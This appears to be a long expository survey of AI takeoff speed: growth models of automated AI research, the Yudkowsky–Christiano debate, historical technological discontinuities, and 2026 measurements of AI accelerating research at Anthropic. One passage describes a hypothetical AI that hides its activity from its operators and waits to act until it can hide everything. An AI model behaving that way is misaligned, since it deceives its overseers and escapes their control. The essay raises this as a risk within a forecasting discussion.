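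In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether one number is enough. In a model with a single S, enough copies of a poor researcher can substitute for a brilliant one. This implies, in his example, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks with given computing power.

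In his model, acceleration with fixed inputs needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does unlimited work on some tasks, but people still have to do the rest. With his value for how badly one task substitutes for another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research to about six times what people manage alone. On nine-tenths of tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to spread its computing power over more and more tasks.

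Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency is usually the tighter constraint. The rate at which it improves is the largest source of uncertainty, with published estimates differing by a factor of ten. A result this close to even odds mostly reflects ignorance, but it does undermine confident claims in either direction.

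### A threshold for current systems

Estimates of r describe what happens once AI does the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough with today's AI to make acceleration *self-sustaining*, meaning that better AI speeds up progress even when the number of people, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

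Their condition multiplies three quantities:

1. the returns to research
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient

An acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. In the simpler model with S, the last two quantities together amount to AI's share of research labour, so when r is 1.25 the threshold is 80%, as found earlier.

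They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third quantity, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and get 6.5. Acceleration therefore becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

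To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold of 15%. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain. The researchers think even 9% is probably too high, because the survey figure is very likely an overestimate.

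That conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity, the rate of algorithmic progress. The collected estimates range from about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, for pretraining alone, to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% at tenfold, and the same 9% would exceed it. At 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. Faster growth in research effort would also raise it. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation leaves this growth out because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input.

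The 9% is an average over more than a year. The effect of one more point has probably been rising, as we would expect if AI's share of research labour has been rising, so an average below the threshold doesn't show that the latest systems are below it. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not reached the threshold yet, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect *growth spurts*, which are temporary accelerations in progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one. Progress on that process could accelerate sharply, but even if it came to need no compute, the total would only halve. The spurt would then end unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Spurts seem most likely where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a model run faster. A company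 could easily mistake a spurt for the beginning of an explosion.

### Compute as a bottleneck

The model so far assumes that more research labour always helps. But researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

In the extreme case, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to do any work. Once all the compute is in use, extra AI labour adds nothing. Total effort then stays constant however good the software gets, and g falls as S^(−β), as it did when a fixed number of people did the work. Any acceleration would stop there unless companies bought more computers or found ways to run experiments with less compute.

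Eth and Davidson think there are plausible ways around this. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need in the past, so researchers may be able to run more experiments on the same computers as software improves. But if they have to test ideas on models near the size of the largest ones, and those keep growing, experiments will need more computing power even as algorithms improve.

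Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute by using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though such results may be a poor guide at the frontier.

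Compute could also limit what good algorithms achieve. Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which an improvement has no effect until the training run is large enough to use it. In that case, automated researchers might produce years' worth of better algorithms and have to wait for data centres large enough to use them. But they add that researchers may have found algorithms of this kind only because they expected compute to keep growing, and might look for different ones if that growth stopped.

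Training time also limits the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time per generation for any self-improvement loop that trains each new model from scratch. Developers can also keep improving an existing model, but it is unclear how far that can go.

These bottlenecks would mostly slow a takeoff, and might stop it, but they wouldn't necessarily make it smoother. For example, if a laboratory has accumulated better algorithms than its computers can run, its AI could improve abruptly when a large new data centre opens.

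### What a smooth equation can show

These calculations don't prove that a takeoff would be continuous, because their equations assume it. S can take any value, each gain in S adds a proportionate amount of labour, and k, *a*, λ and β stay constant. Such equations produce a smooth curve whether growth accelerates or fades. Eth and Davidson say they let variables grow continuously for simplicity, though in reality they should grow in small steps.

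The equation does not rule out a jump either. Suppose someone discovers a method that makes software ten times better overnight. With β = 0.8 and AI doing the research, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.58. The equation describes progress after the discovery as well as it did before, but it doesn't explain why the discovery happened. The speed of progress would also change suddenly if *a* rose suddenly, for example because AI mastered a skill that had held up everything else.

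The models show that a feedback loop can produce very fast growth without a sudden jump, even when returns to research are above 1. Yudkowsky was right that steady growth needs a precise balance between the gains and the rising difficulty of ideas. When the gains outweigh the rising difficulty, growth accelerates, but the acceleration may take years to build up. Someone who expects it to happen in a week needs a further reason, such as a very short generation time or a sudden discovery. Anyone who expects a smooth path likewise needs evidence from outside the equation that software will improve in small steps.

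## The objection that self-improvement arrives in a jump

The growth models assume that software improves in small steps. Some writers think AI systems may instead be nearly useless at improving AI until somebody makes the right change, and very good at it immediately afterwards.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which models how advanced AI might develop, distinguishes such jumps from an intelligence explosion and gives two examples that need no self-improvement. Early AI might lack several essential components and do little until someone adds the last one. Or there might be so much spare hardware that developers could scale up a new system almost at once. Either kind of jump could take a project straight from a weak self-improver to a strong one, because the new system would suddenly be better at AI research, among other things.

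### The threshold at k = 1

In a nuclear pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In Yudkowsky's comparison with AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to an average of 0.5 more, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of two including the first. If k is 0.9, the total is ten. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

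Yudkowsky grants that an almost critical nuclear pile came first, but he thinks people could learn little from it. Earlier nuclear experiments had produced hardly any net power. Similarly, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the Flyer.

Christiano has described how he thinks the comparison is supposed to work for AI. Early systems can improve some parts of their own design. They make quick gains there, but the gains run out because the systems depend on people for the other parts. Eventually a single innovation lets AI improve enough of the design for k to pass 1. Progress then accelerates without people and goes much faster than human research ever did. Before that innovation, people still do most of the research and the world looks fairly ordinary.

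He expects a more gradual change. Improving AI is one of many jobs people do, and he sees no reason for AI to master it long before the others. His guess, which he called made up, was that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. Within AI research, it would take over some parts while people kept doing the rest. On this view, k passes 1 well before takeoff, and little changes at that point because progress, though accelerating, is still slow by human standards.

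A small calculation shows how both could be right about k. Suppose people contribute 10 improvements a month, and each improvement leads to k more the next month. If k is 0.9, the total settles at 100 a month. The table shows what happens if k then rises to about 1 and stays there.

| New value of k | Improvements a month, after one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 109 | 202 | 731 |
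| 1.00 | 110 | 220 | 1,300 |
| 1.01 | 111 | 240 | 2,630 |

Nobody at the laboratory could tell from the first month's results whether k was above or below 1. As with neutrons, the difference would show sooner if rounds were shorter. But a large enough discovery could make the change abrupt even with monthly rounds. If k went from 0.9 to 1.5, the monthly total would rise about 155-fold within a year. How far a discovery takes k past 1 therefore matters more than whether it takes k past 1 at all.

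In 2022, Christiano expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, with a median guess of about a trillion. In the scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, AI could double the pace of AI research while it was still of little use elsewhere.

One of Yudkowsky's allies in this exchange has given up part of the comparison, suspecting that one or both of them had confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds. To this ally, self-improvement also seemed harder to start in a huge, opaque neural network than in a cleanly designed mind, so it might not matter until after the most dangerous period. The ally still expected jumps, like the one that separated people from chimpanzees.

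### Small differences in design, large differences in effect

In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky also objected that *Takeoff speeds* assumes, more generally, that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also said that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained only a small amount of innovation compared with earlier AI.

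His most troubling example is an AI that gradually gets better at hiding what it does from its operators. It has good reason to wait while it can hide 95% of its activity, but good reason to act once it can hide everything. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even though its skill at hiding improved smoothly. If so, it seems less likely that weak systems will rebel early and fail, as Barnett hopes.

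AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues, in reply to threshold arguments in general, that crossing a threshold need not cause a large jump in value for money. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across the board.) Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make one. Bullet speed may jump, but the buyer pays much more for a much better gun, so value for money hardly jumps. AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

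The reply that developers will build weaker versions first is fairly good for thresholds they can see and want to cross, such as a useful speed-up in research. Nobody is paying for an AI that can hide its intentions, so developers don't have the same incentive to build weaker versions of that ability first.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and diverged recently by evolutionary standards. Yet humans have reached the Moon, and chimpanzees haven't come close. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small change to a mind can enormously increase what it can do.

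Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for producing technology. A process that makes steady progress on one measure can produce sudden changes on measures it doesn't select for. AI developers, however, do care about usefulness and test every version for it. AI Impacts infers that selecting for human-like success could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. It also doubts that the human advantage lies mainly in individual brains. Language lets people share discoveries, so groups may have become far more capable without a comparable change in their members.

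Yudkowsky thinks this reply shows only that the circumstances differ, not that the path will be smooth for AI. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it could add only a modest number of genes to a chimpanzee-like ancestor. The resulting brain, which had evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people, turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. So at least once, a small design change unlocked many abilities together, and AI developers might come across another such change. He concedes that *gradient descent*, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, follows a somewhat more gradual path.

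*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in Christiano's reply: that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along, and that people will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable. The essay tests the first claim by examining whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture.

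A positive answer would help both sides. It would support Christiano, because it would mean that evolution had left unused an easy improvement that someone who wanted it could have made earlier. But it would also mean that there are easy changes with very large effects. Christiano's position would then depend on developers finding them early, while the rest of the system is still too poor for the effects to be dramatic. One response to the essay was that developers needn't be better optimisers than evolution to do this, since they only need to aim at the right thing. Culture is useful to people almost by definition, even though it may bring little immediate benefit to an animal's fitness.

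Another version of the argument compares AI training to evolution. Evolution built brains that learn within a lifetime and pass on what they learn, and culture then changed far faster than genes. Training might likewise produce an AI whose own learning outpaces the training process. Pope rejects this analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The analogy does seem to depend on the fact that genes carry very little of what an animal learns to its offspring, so there was a great deal to gain once animals could pass on learning in another way. Language models already learn from the written record of human culture, and they have no obvious bottleneck of the same kind to escape.

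Christiano has a harder time explaining differences among people. One of his readers pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was far better at developing technology than an average person. Christiano answered that his argument still applies, though less strongly, since evolution came closer to selecting people for technical talent. He compared the gap with running, where being four standard deviations faster than the average half-marathon runner is comparable to making a car 50% faster. He then found that successive 50% gains in the land speed record had come about eight years apart, which was faster than he had expected, and he admitted that this seemed to undermine his point. If information technology improves ten times as fast, going from an ordinary person to von Neumann would take about ten months.

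Ten months is very short, but it leaves room for many intermediate systems. The chimpanzee argument is good evidence that minds can have thresholds, but it relies on a single case, and the process that produced that case differed from AI development in the respect Christiano considers most important.

### Algorithms that don't work until they are finished

A simpler objection comes from programming. niplav (2024) points out in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* that an algorithm that is 99% finished usually gives none of the benefit, because it doesn't work. niplav believes that much better methods of thinking than the brain's are available, and gives a 40% chance that AI systems could move towards them within days.

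This objection mistakenly equates an inferior algorithm with an unfinished one. For example, one way to find which run of neighbouring numbers in a list has the largest sum is to check every possible run. Kadane's algorithm is faster because it goes through the list only once. Half of Kadane's algorithm would be useless, but checking every run is a complete method that gives the right answer. A weak self-improver would be like this slower method, complete but inferior.

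Still, the gap between those two methods is large. A list of 1,000 numbers contains about 500,000 runs to check. A list of a million contains about 500 billion, while Kadane's algorithm takes roughly a million steps. The methods belong to different *complexity classes*, meaning that their work grows at different rates as the problem gets bigger. A reader of *Takeoff speeds* suggested that AI might jump in this way. If researchers are solving some crucial part of self-improvement with a method from a slower class, whoever finds a better one gets a huge speed-up, immediately if the hardware is already there.

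Christiano asked for examples. The reader had proposed that a convincing one should involve a new method something like 100 times faster on problems of the size people were already solving. Christiano said he knew of no such case with a significant economic impact. He said he would probably change his view a lot if such cases were common, and that even one would make him more sympathetic.

The reader answered with a single case from their own unpublished research, which they thought would probably never be commercially viable. They also conceded that such jumps are uncommon in problems that many people care about. Once a method is in nearly the best possible class, no giant gains remain, so most problems see a jump of this size perhaps once or twice in history, if ever. Jumps are more frequent in the many small problems that hardly anyone works on.

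niplav has similar doubts. The surprising algorithms that researchers find are usually "galactic", which means that they win only on problems too large to occur in practice. For multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), theorists have repeatedly found methods that are faster in principle, yet programmers who want more than the ordinary method still use Strassen's much older one. niplav was also less optimistic after seeing how well old chess algorithms perform on new hardware.

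These concessions fit Christiano's view that big jumps are rarer in areas where more people are working (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He holds this view most firmly about industries as large as machine learning or semiconductors. But the history of popular problems is a poor guide if automating research depends on some part of the problem that few people have studied.

### One missing part

Whether a breakthrough in one part of a system changes the whole depends on how the parts fit together. According to *AGI continues default trends*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, computers and economies progress smoothly because they have many interacting components, whereas flight and nuclear weapons followed from a few simple physical principles. If an economy is the sum of 100 equal parts and one grows tenfold overnight, the total rises by only 9%.

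Research may not add up like that, because it may require several skills at once. An AI system that can write code but can't decide which experiments to run won't finish any research by writing more code.

For now, people can supply most of the abilities that AI lacks, which is why weak AI is already useful. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation. Drivers have used computers to find their way for years, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. But drivers can't use a computer's quick reactions while still steering themselves. Some of AI's advantages will therefore go unused until AI can do the whole task without people.

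Research could speed up abruptly when AI learns to do the last tasks that still need people. Suppose AI works 1,000 times as fast as people, and nobody can skip any task or replace it with another. If AI can do the tasks that used to take up 95% of researchers' time, research goes about 20 times as fast, because people still have to do the remaining 5%. At 99% the figure is about 91, at 99.9% it is about 500, and at 100% it is 1,000. If the last 5% is a single skill, research suddenly becomes about 50 times faster when AI masters it. If it consists of hundreds of small tasks that AI learns one after another, the speed-up rises through the values in between. Christiano's picture of gradual automation requires the second case, or at least enough flexibility for researchers to work around what AI can't do.

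### Unused hardware and unapplied knowledge

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI might improve very quickly after reaching human level, because it could draw on existing resources. For instance, its developers could buy far more hardware, or the AI could read the whole internet. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg have similarly argued that if a new algorithm needs much less computing power than the world already has, people can use it to its full potential immediately.

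Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asked why the resources would still be unused. An AI that can read at superhuman speed has presumably already read most of the internet at an earlier, less capable stage. Likewise, if hardware is cheap and makes up for poor software, earlier AIs would presumably already be using it. Such resources look enormous only if one imagines an AI that appears at human level without weaker versions before it.

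AI Impacts makes a related argument about copying. A developer can run many copies of a new AI as soon as it works, which might look like a sudden increase in the world's intelligence, but any new program can be copied this way. Copying a new audio player doesn't transform anything, because every computer already has one that is slightly worse. A surplus of hardware can thus make a jump much larger once something else has caused it, but doesn't easily cause one.

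One reader replied to Grace that AI might suddenly gain the ability to use a resource, for example if weaker systems couldn't read at all, but admitted that the sudden appearance of that ability would itself need explaining. A human-level AI might also earn or steal money for hardware that its developers couldn't afford, though this is more plausible for a small team than for a project with a government's budget.

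A better counter-reply is that AI may use a resource badly for a long time and then start to use it well. A different commentator imagined copying their own mind at age 12 and letting the copies study the internet for 1,000 subjective years. They expected little to come of it, because the copies could read everything without learning what was in it. Copies of the same person at 19 had some chance of producing extremely useful research, because they might plan their studies, divide up the work and tell good ideas from bad ones. The commentator found it plausible that the skill of using a resource well appears suddenly, though nothing in the thought experiment shows why copies aged 15 wouldn't do moderately well.

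### A survey of past jumps

All these arguments rely heavily on intuition about what technology is normally like. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) tried to replace some of that intuition with data. The researchers collected possible examples of sudden progress from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each example they chose one or more measures, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and looked for historical data.

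They then measured each new record in years of progress at the earlier rate and subtracted the time that had passed since the last record. A record that contained 100 years of progress but came five years after the last one was a discontinuity of 95 years. They counted anything over ten years, and called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100. They called it robust if they judged, case by case, that the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be convincing.

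They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years across the 38 trends, caused by 63 separate events. Most of the discontinuities were in noisy or sparse data. The following ten events passed the strictest test.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
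| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | more than 100 |
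| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these involve thresholds. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that someone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted the jump in advance. Nuclear weapons need a critical mass of material, and they drew on newly discovered physics and an enormous budget. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

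Other jumps came from unusual demand. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea, and it ran at a loss for years.

Jumps were much more common in secondary features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to their purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends that had a sharp change of this sort, 14 had at least one that coincided with a jump. In superconductors, for example, the first of a new family of materials was only modestly ahead of the trend in 1986, but a much better one followed within a year, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4.

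### What the base rate can show about AI

AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate of large discontinuities extremely low, and found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception. After the longer investigation, Grace wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Of the trends studied, 32% had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Given how the researchers chose the trends, this is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a broader sample, and Sempere's figure of 24% comes from its 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. If a closer look confirmed a third of these jumps as large and robust, the rate would be about 8%. The discussion there suggests that even this may be too high.

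The estimated chance of a jump during a takeoff depends on whether past jumps are counted per year or per new record. In the trends that AI Impacts studied, large, robust discontinuities occurred about once in 1,000 years, which implies a chance of about 1% over a ten-year takeoff. About 1.4% of new records were discontinuities of this kind, so if 30 successive AI systems each set a record, the chance of at least one would be around a third. Large jumps also accounted for 14% of total progress. The per-record estimate seems more accurate for a takeoff, because records would come unusually fast, but it still relies on trends chosen for their jumps.

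The speed of AI research is close to what developers want, so on the survey's evidence it should jump less often than a secondary feature would. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, contained no discontinuity of more than ten years. This is weak evidence against a jump, because the image data covered only a couple of years. None of the ten large events involved a technology taking over its own development, so the survey doesn't test the feedback loop.

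The *Great Eastern* shows that when growth is accelerating, the size of a jump depends heavily on the trend it is measured against. The 400-year figure comes from assuming that ships had been growing exponentially. But the size of British warships fitted a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. A forecaster who relied on the hyperbola would have found the ship unsurprising but been badly wrong about what followed. The equations for self-improvement can produce the same kind of curve, so a jump in AI could look small against a forecast that was about to fail.

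AI Impacts also set its minimum very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. The survey would not have counted a step worth nine years of progress. If ability doubles every four months, such a step contains 27 doublings, which multiply ability more than a hundred-million-fold. At the same rate, a step worth one year would make a system eight times as able, which could put one project well ahead of competitors that had been only a few months behind.

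## What AI systems have contributed to AI research so far

AI systems have begun to take over their own development, which none of the technologies behind the ten large breaks in the AI Impacts survey did. We can therefore examine whether the first such systems were weak at this work and whether the next were only slightly better. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and took most of the measurements itself.

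### Writing code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

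The amount of code merged is a slightly better indication of how much faster the research went than the share of lines, which shows only who wrote the code. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work for longer without help. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 figure.

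Anthropic says the count of lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. When code takes less effort to write, people also write code they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would have done otherwise, so the company evidently had not thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. The fixes still add to the count of lines just as essential code does.

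Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, tried to estimate how much more research the eightfold figure implies. He assumed that the new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones. If so, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. In one common type of model, for example, research output is the product of code and everything else, each raised to the power of its share of the work. Eight times as much code then gives 2.8 times as much research if coding is half of the work, and twice as much if coding is a third. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

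In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, 130 members of its research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was a fourfold gain, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's surveys and recommended larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, informal polls by October gave an average gain of about twelvefold for the best internal model, double what staff had reported a few months earlier.

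### Running experiments and choosing them

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In eleven months, Claude's speedup therefore went from slightly below what a skilled researcher achieves in a working day to 13 times that, doubling every 2.7 months on average.

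The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. The task also has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate, and much research has neither.

Anthropic tested models' research judgement using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a direction that led the work astray, showed various models only the session up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the AI had suggested the better step. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

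These numbers overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had done badly. In 127 other cases, where the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The change in the results over time is more useful than their level. Research could speed up abruptly if the last work left to people depended on a single skill that AI acquired all at once. Knowing what to try next is the obvious candidate for that skill, and the models improved at it by 13 percentage points in five months on this test.

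### Whole projects

In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

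*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports much less success. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Still, the agents did well when a score measured their progress and badly when experts had to judge the quality of the research.

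OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Ramez Naam (2026), a technology writer, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat.

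Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role in all of its AI research instead of in selected projects. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without people. Anthropic's own models rated the company's work from Slack messages and other internal records. They put less than 1% of it at level 4 in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, they put more than 90% at level 3 or 4 and none at level 5.

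The share of research tasks that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but such a share can rise abruptly while ability rises steadily. Suppose that the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve and that AI leads every task below some level of difficulty. That level has to rise by 1.7 standard deviations for the share to go from 1% to 26%. If it rises by the same amount in each of the next two six-month periods, the share will reach about 85% and then more than 99%. The share also doesn't measure speed, since a task that Claude leads could take as long as it did before.

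### Whether progress as a whole has sped up

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

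Anthropic's models are improving faster, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR concluded AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

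As recently as September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR's finding is compatible with that. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is less than double. METR also had more recent data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an overall acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released.

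Neither figure is very secure. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, which would make the later rate look faster. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement, writing that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

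Both the size and the shape of the acceleration matter for continuity. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the models Anthropic has released are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. With the unreleased models added, the data better fit a lasting rise in the rate, which would be a kink rather than a jump. The distinction is still uncertain because it depends on a few data points from inside one company.

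To double overall AI progress, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of past growth and compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speed-up in algorithmic progress.

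Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so progressing two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the gain in labour may have to be around tenfold by now, though she calls this very uncertain. Her figure is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported in polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence.

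A twelvefold gain would also exceed the ninefold gain that Cunningham and colleagues calculated would be needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But that threshold is for Opus 4.8, and it rises by 15% with each further point on the capabilities index, so it is higher for a stronger internal model.

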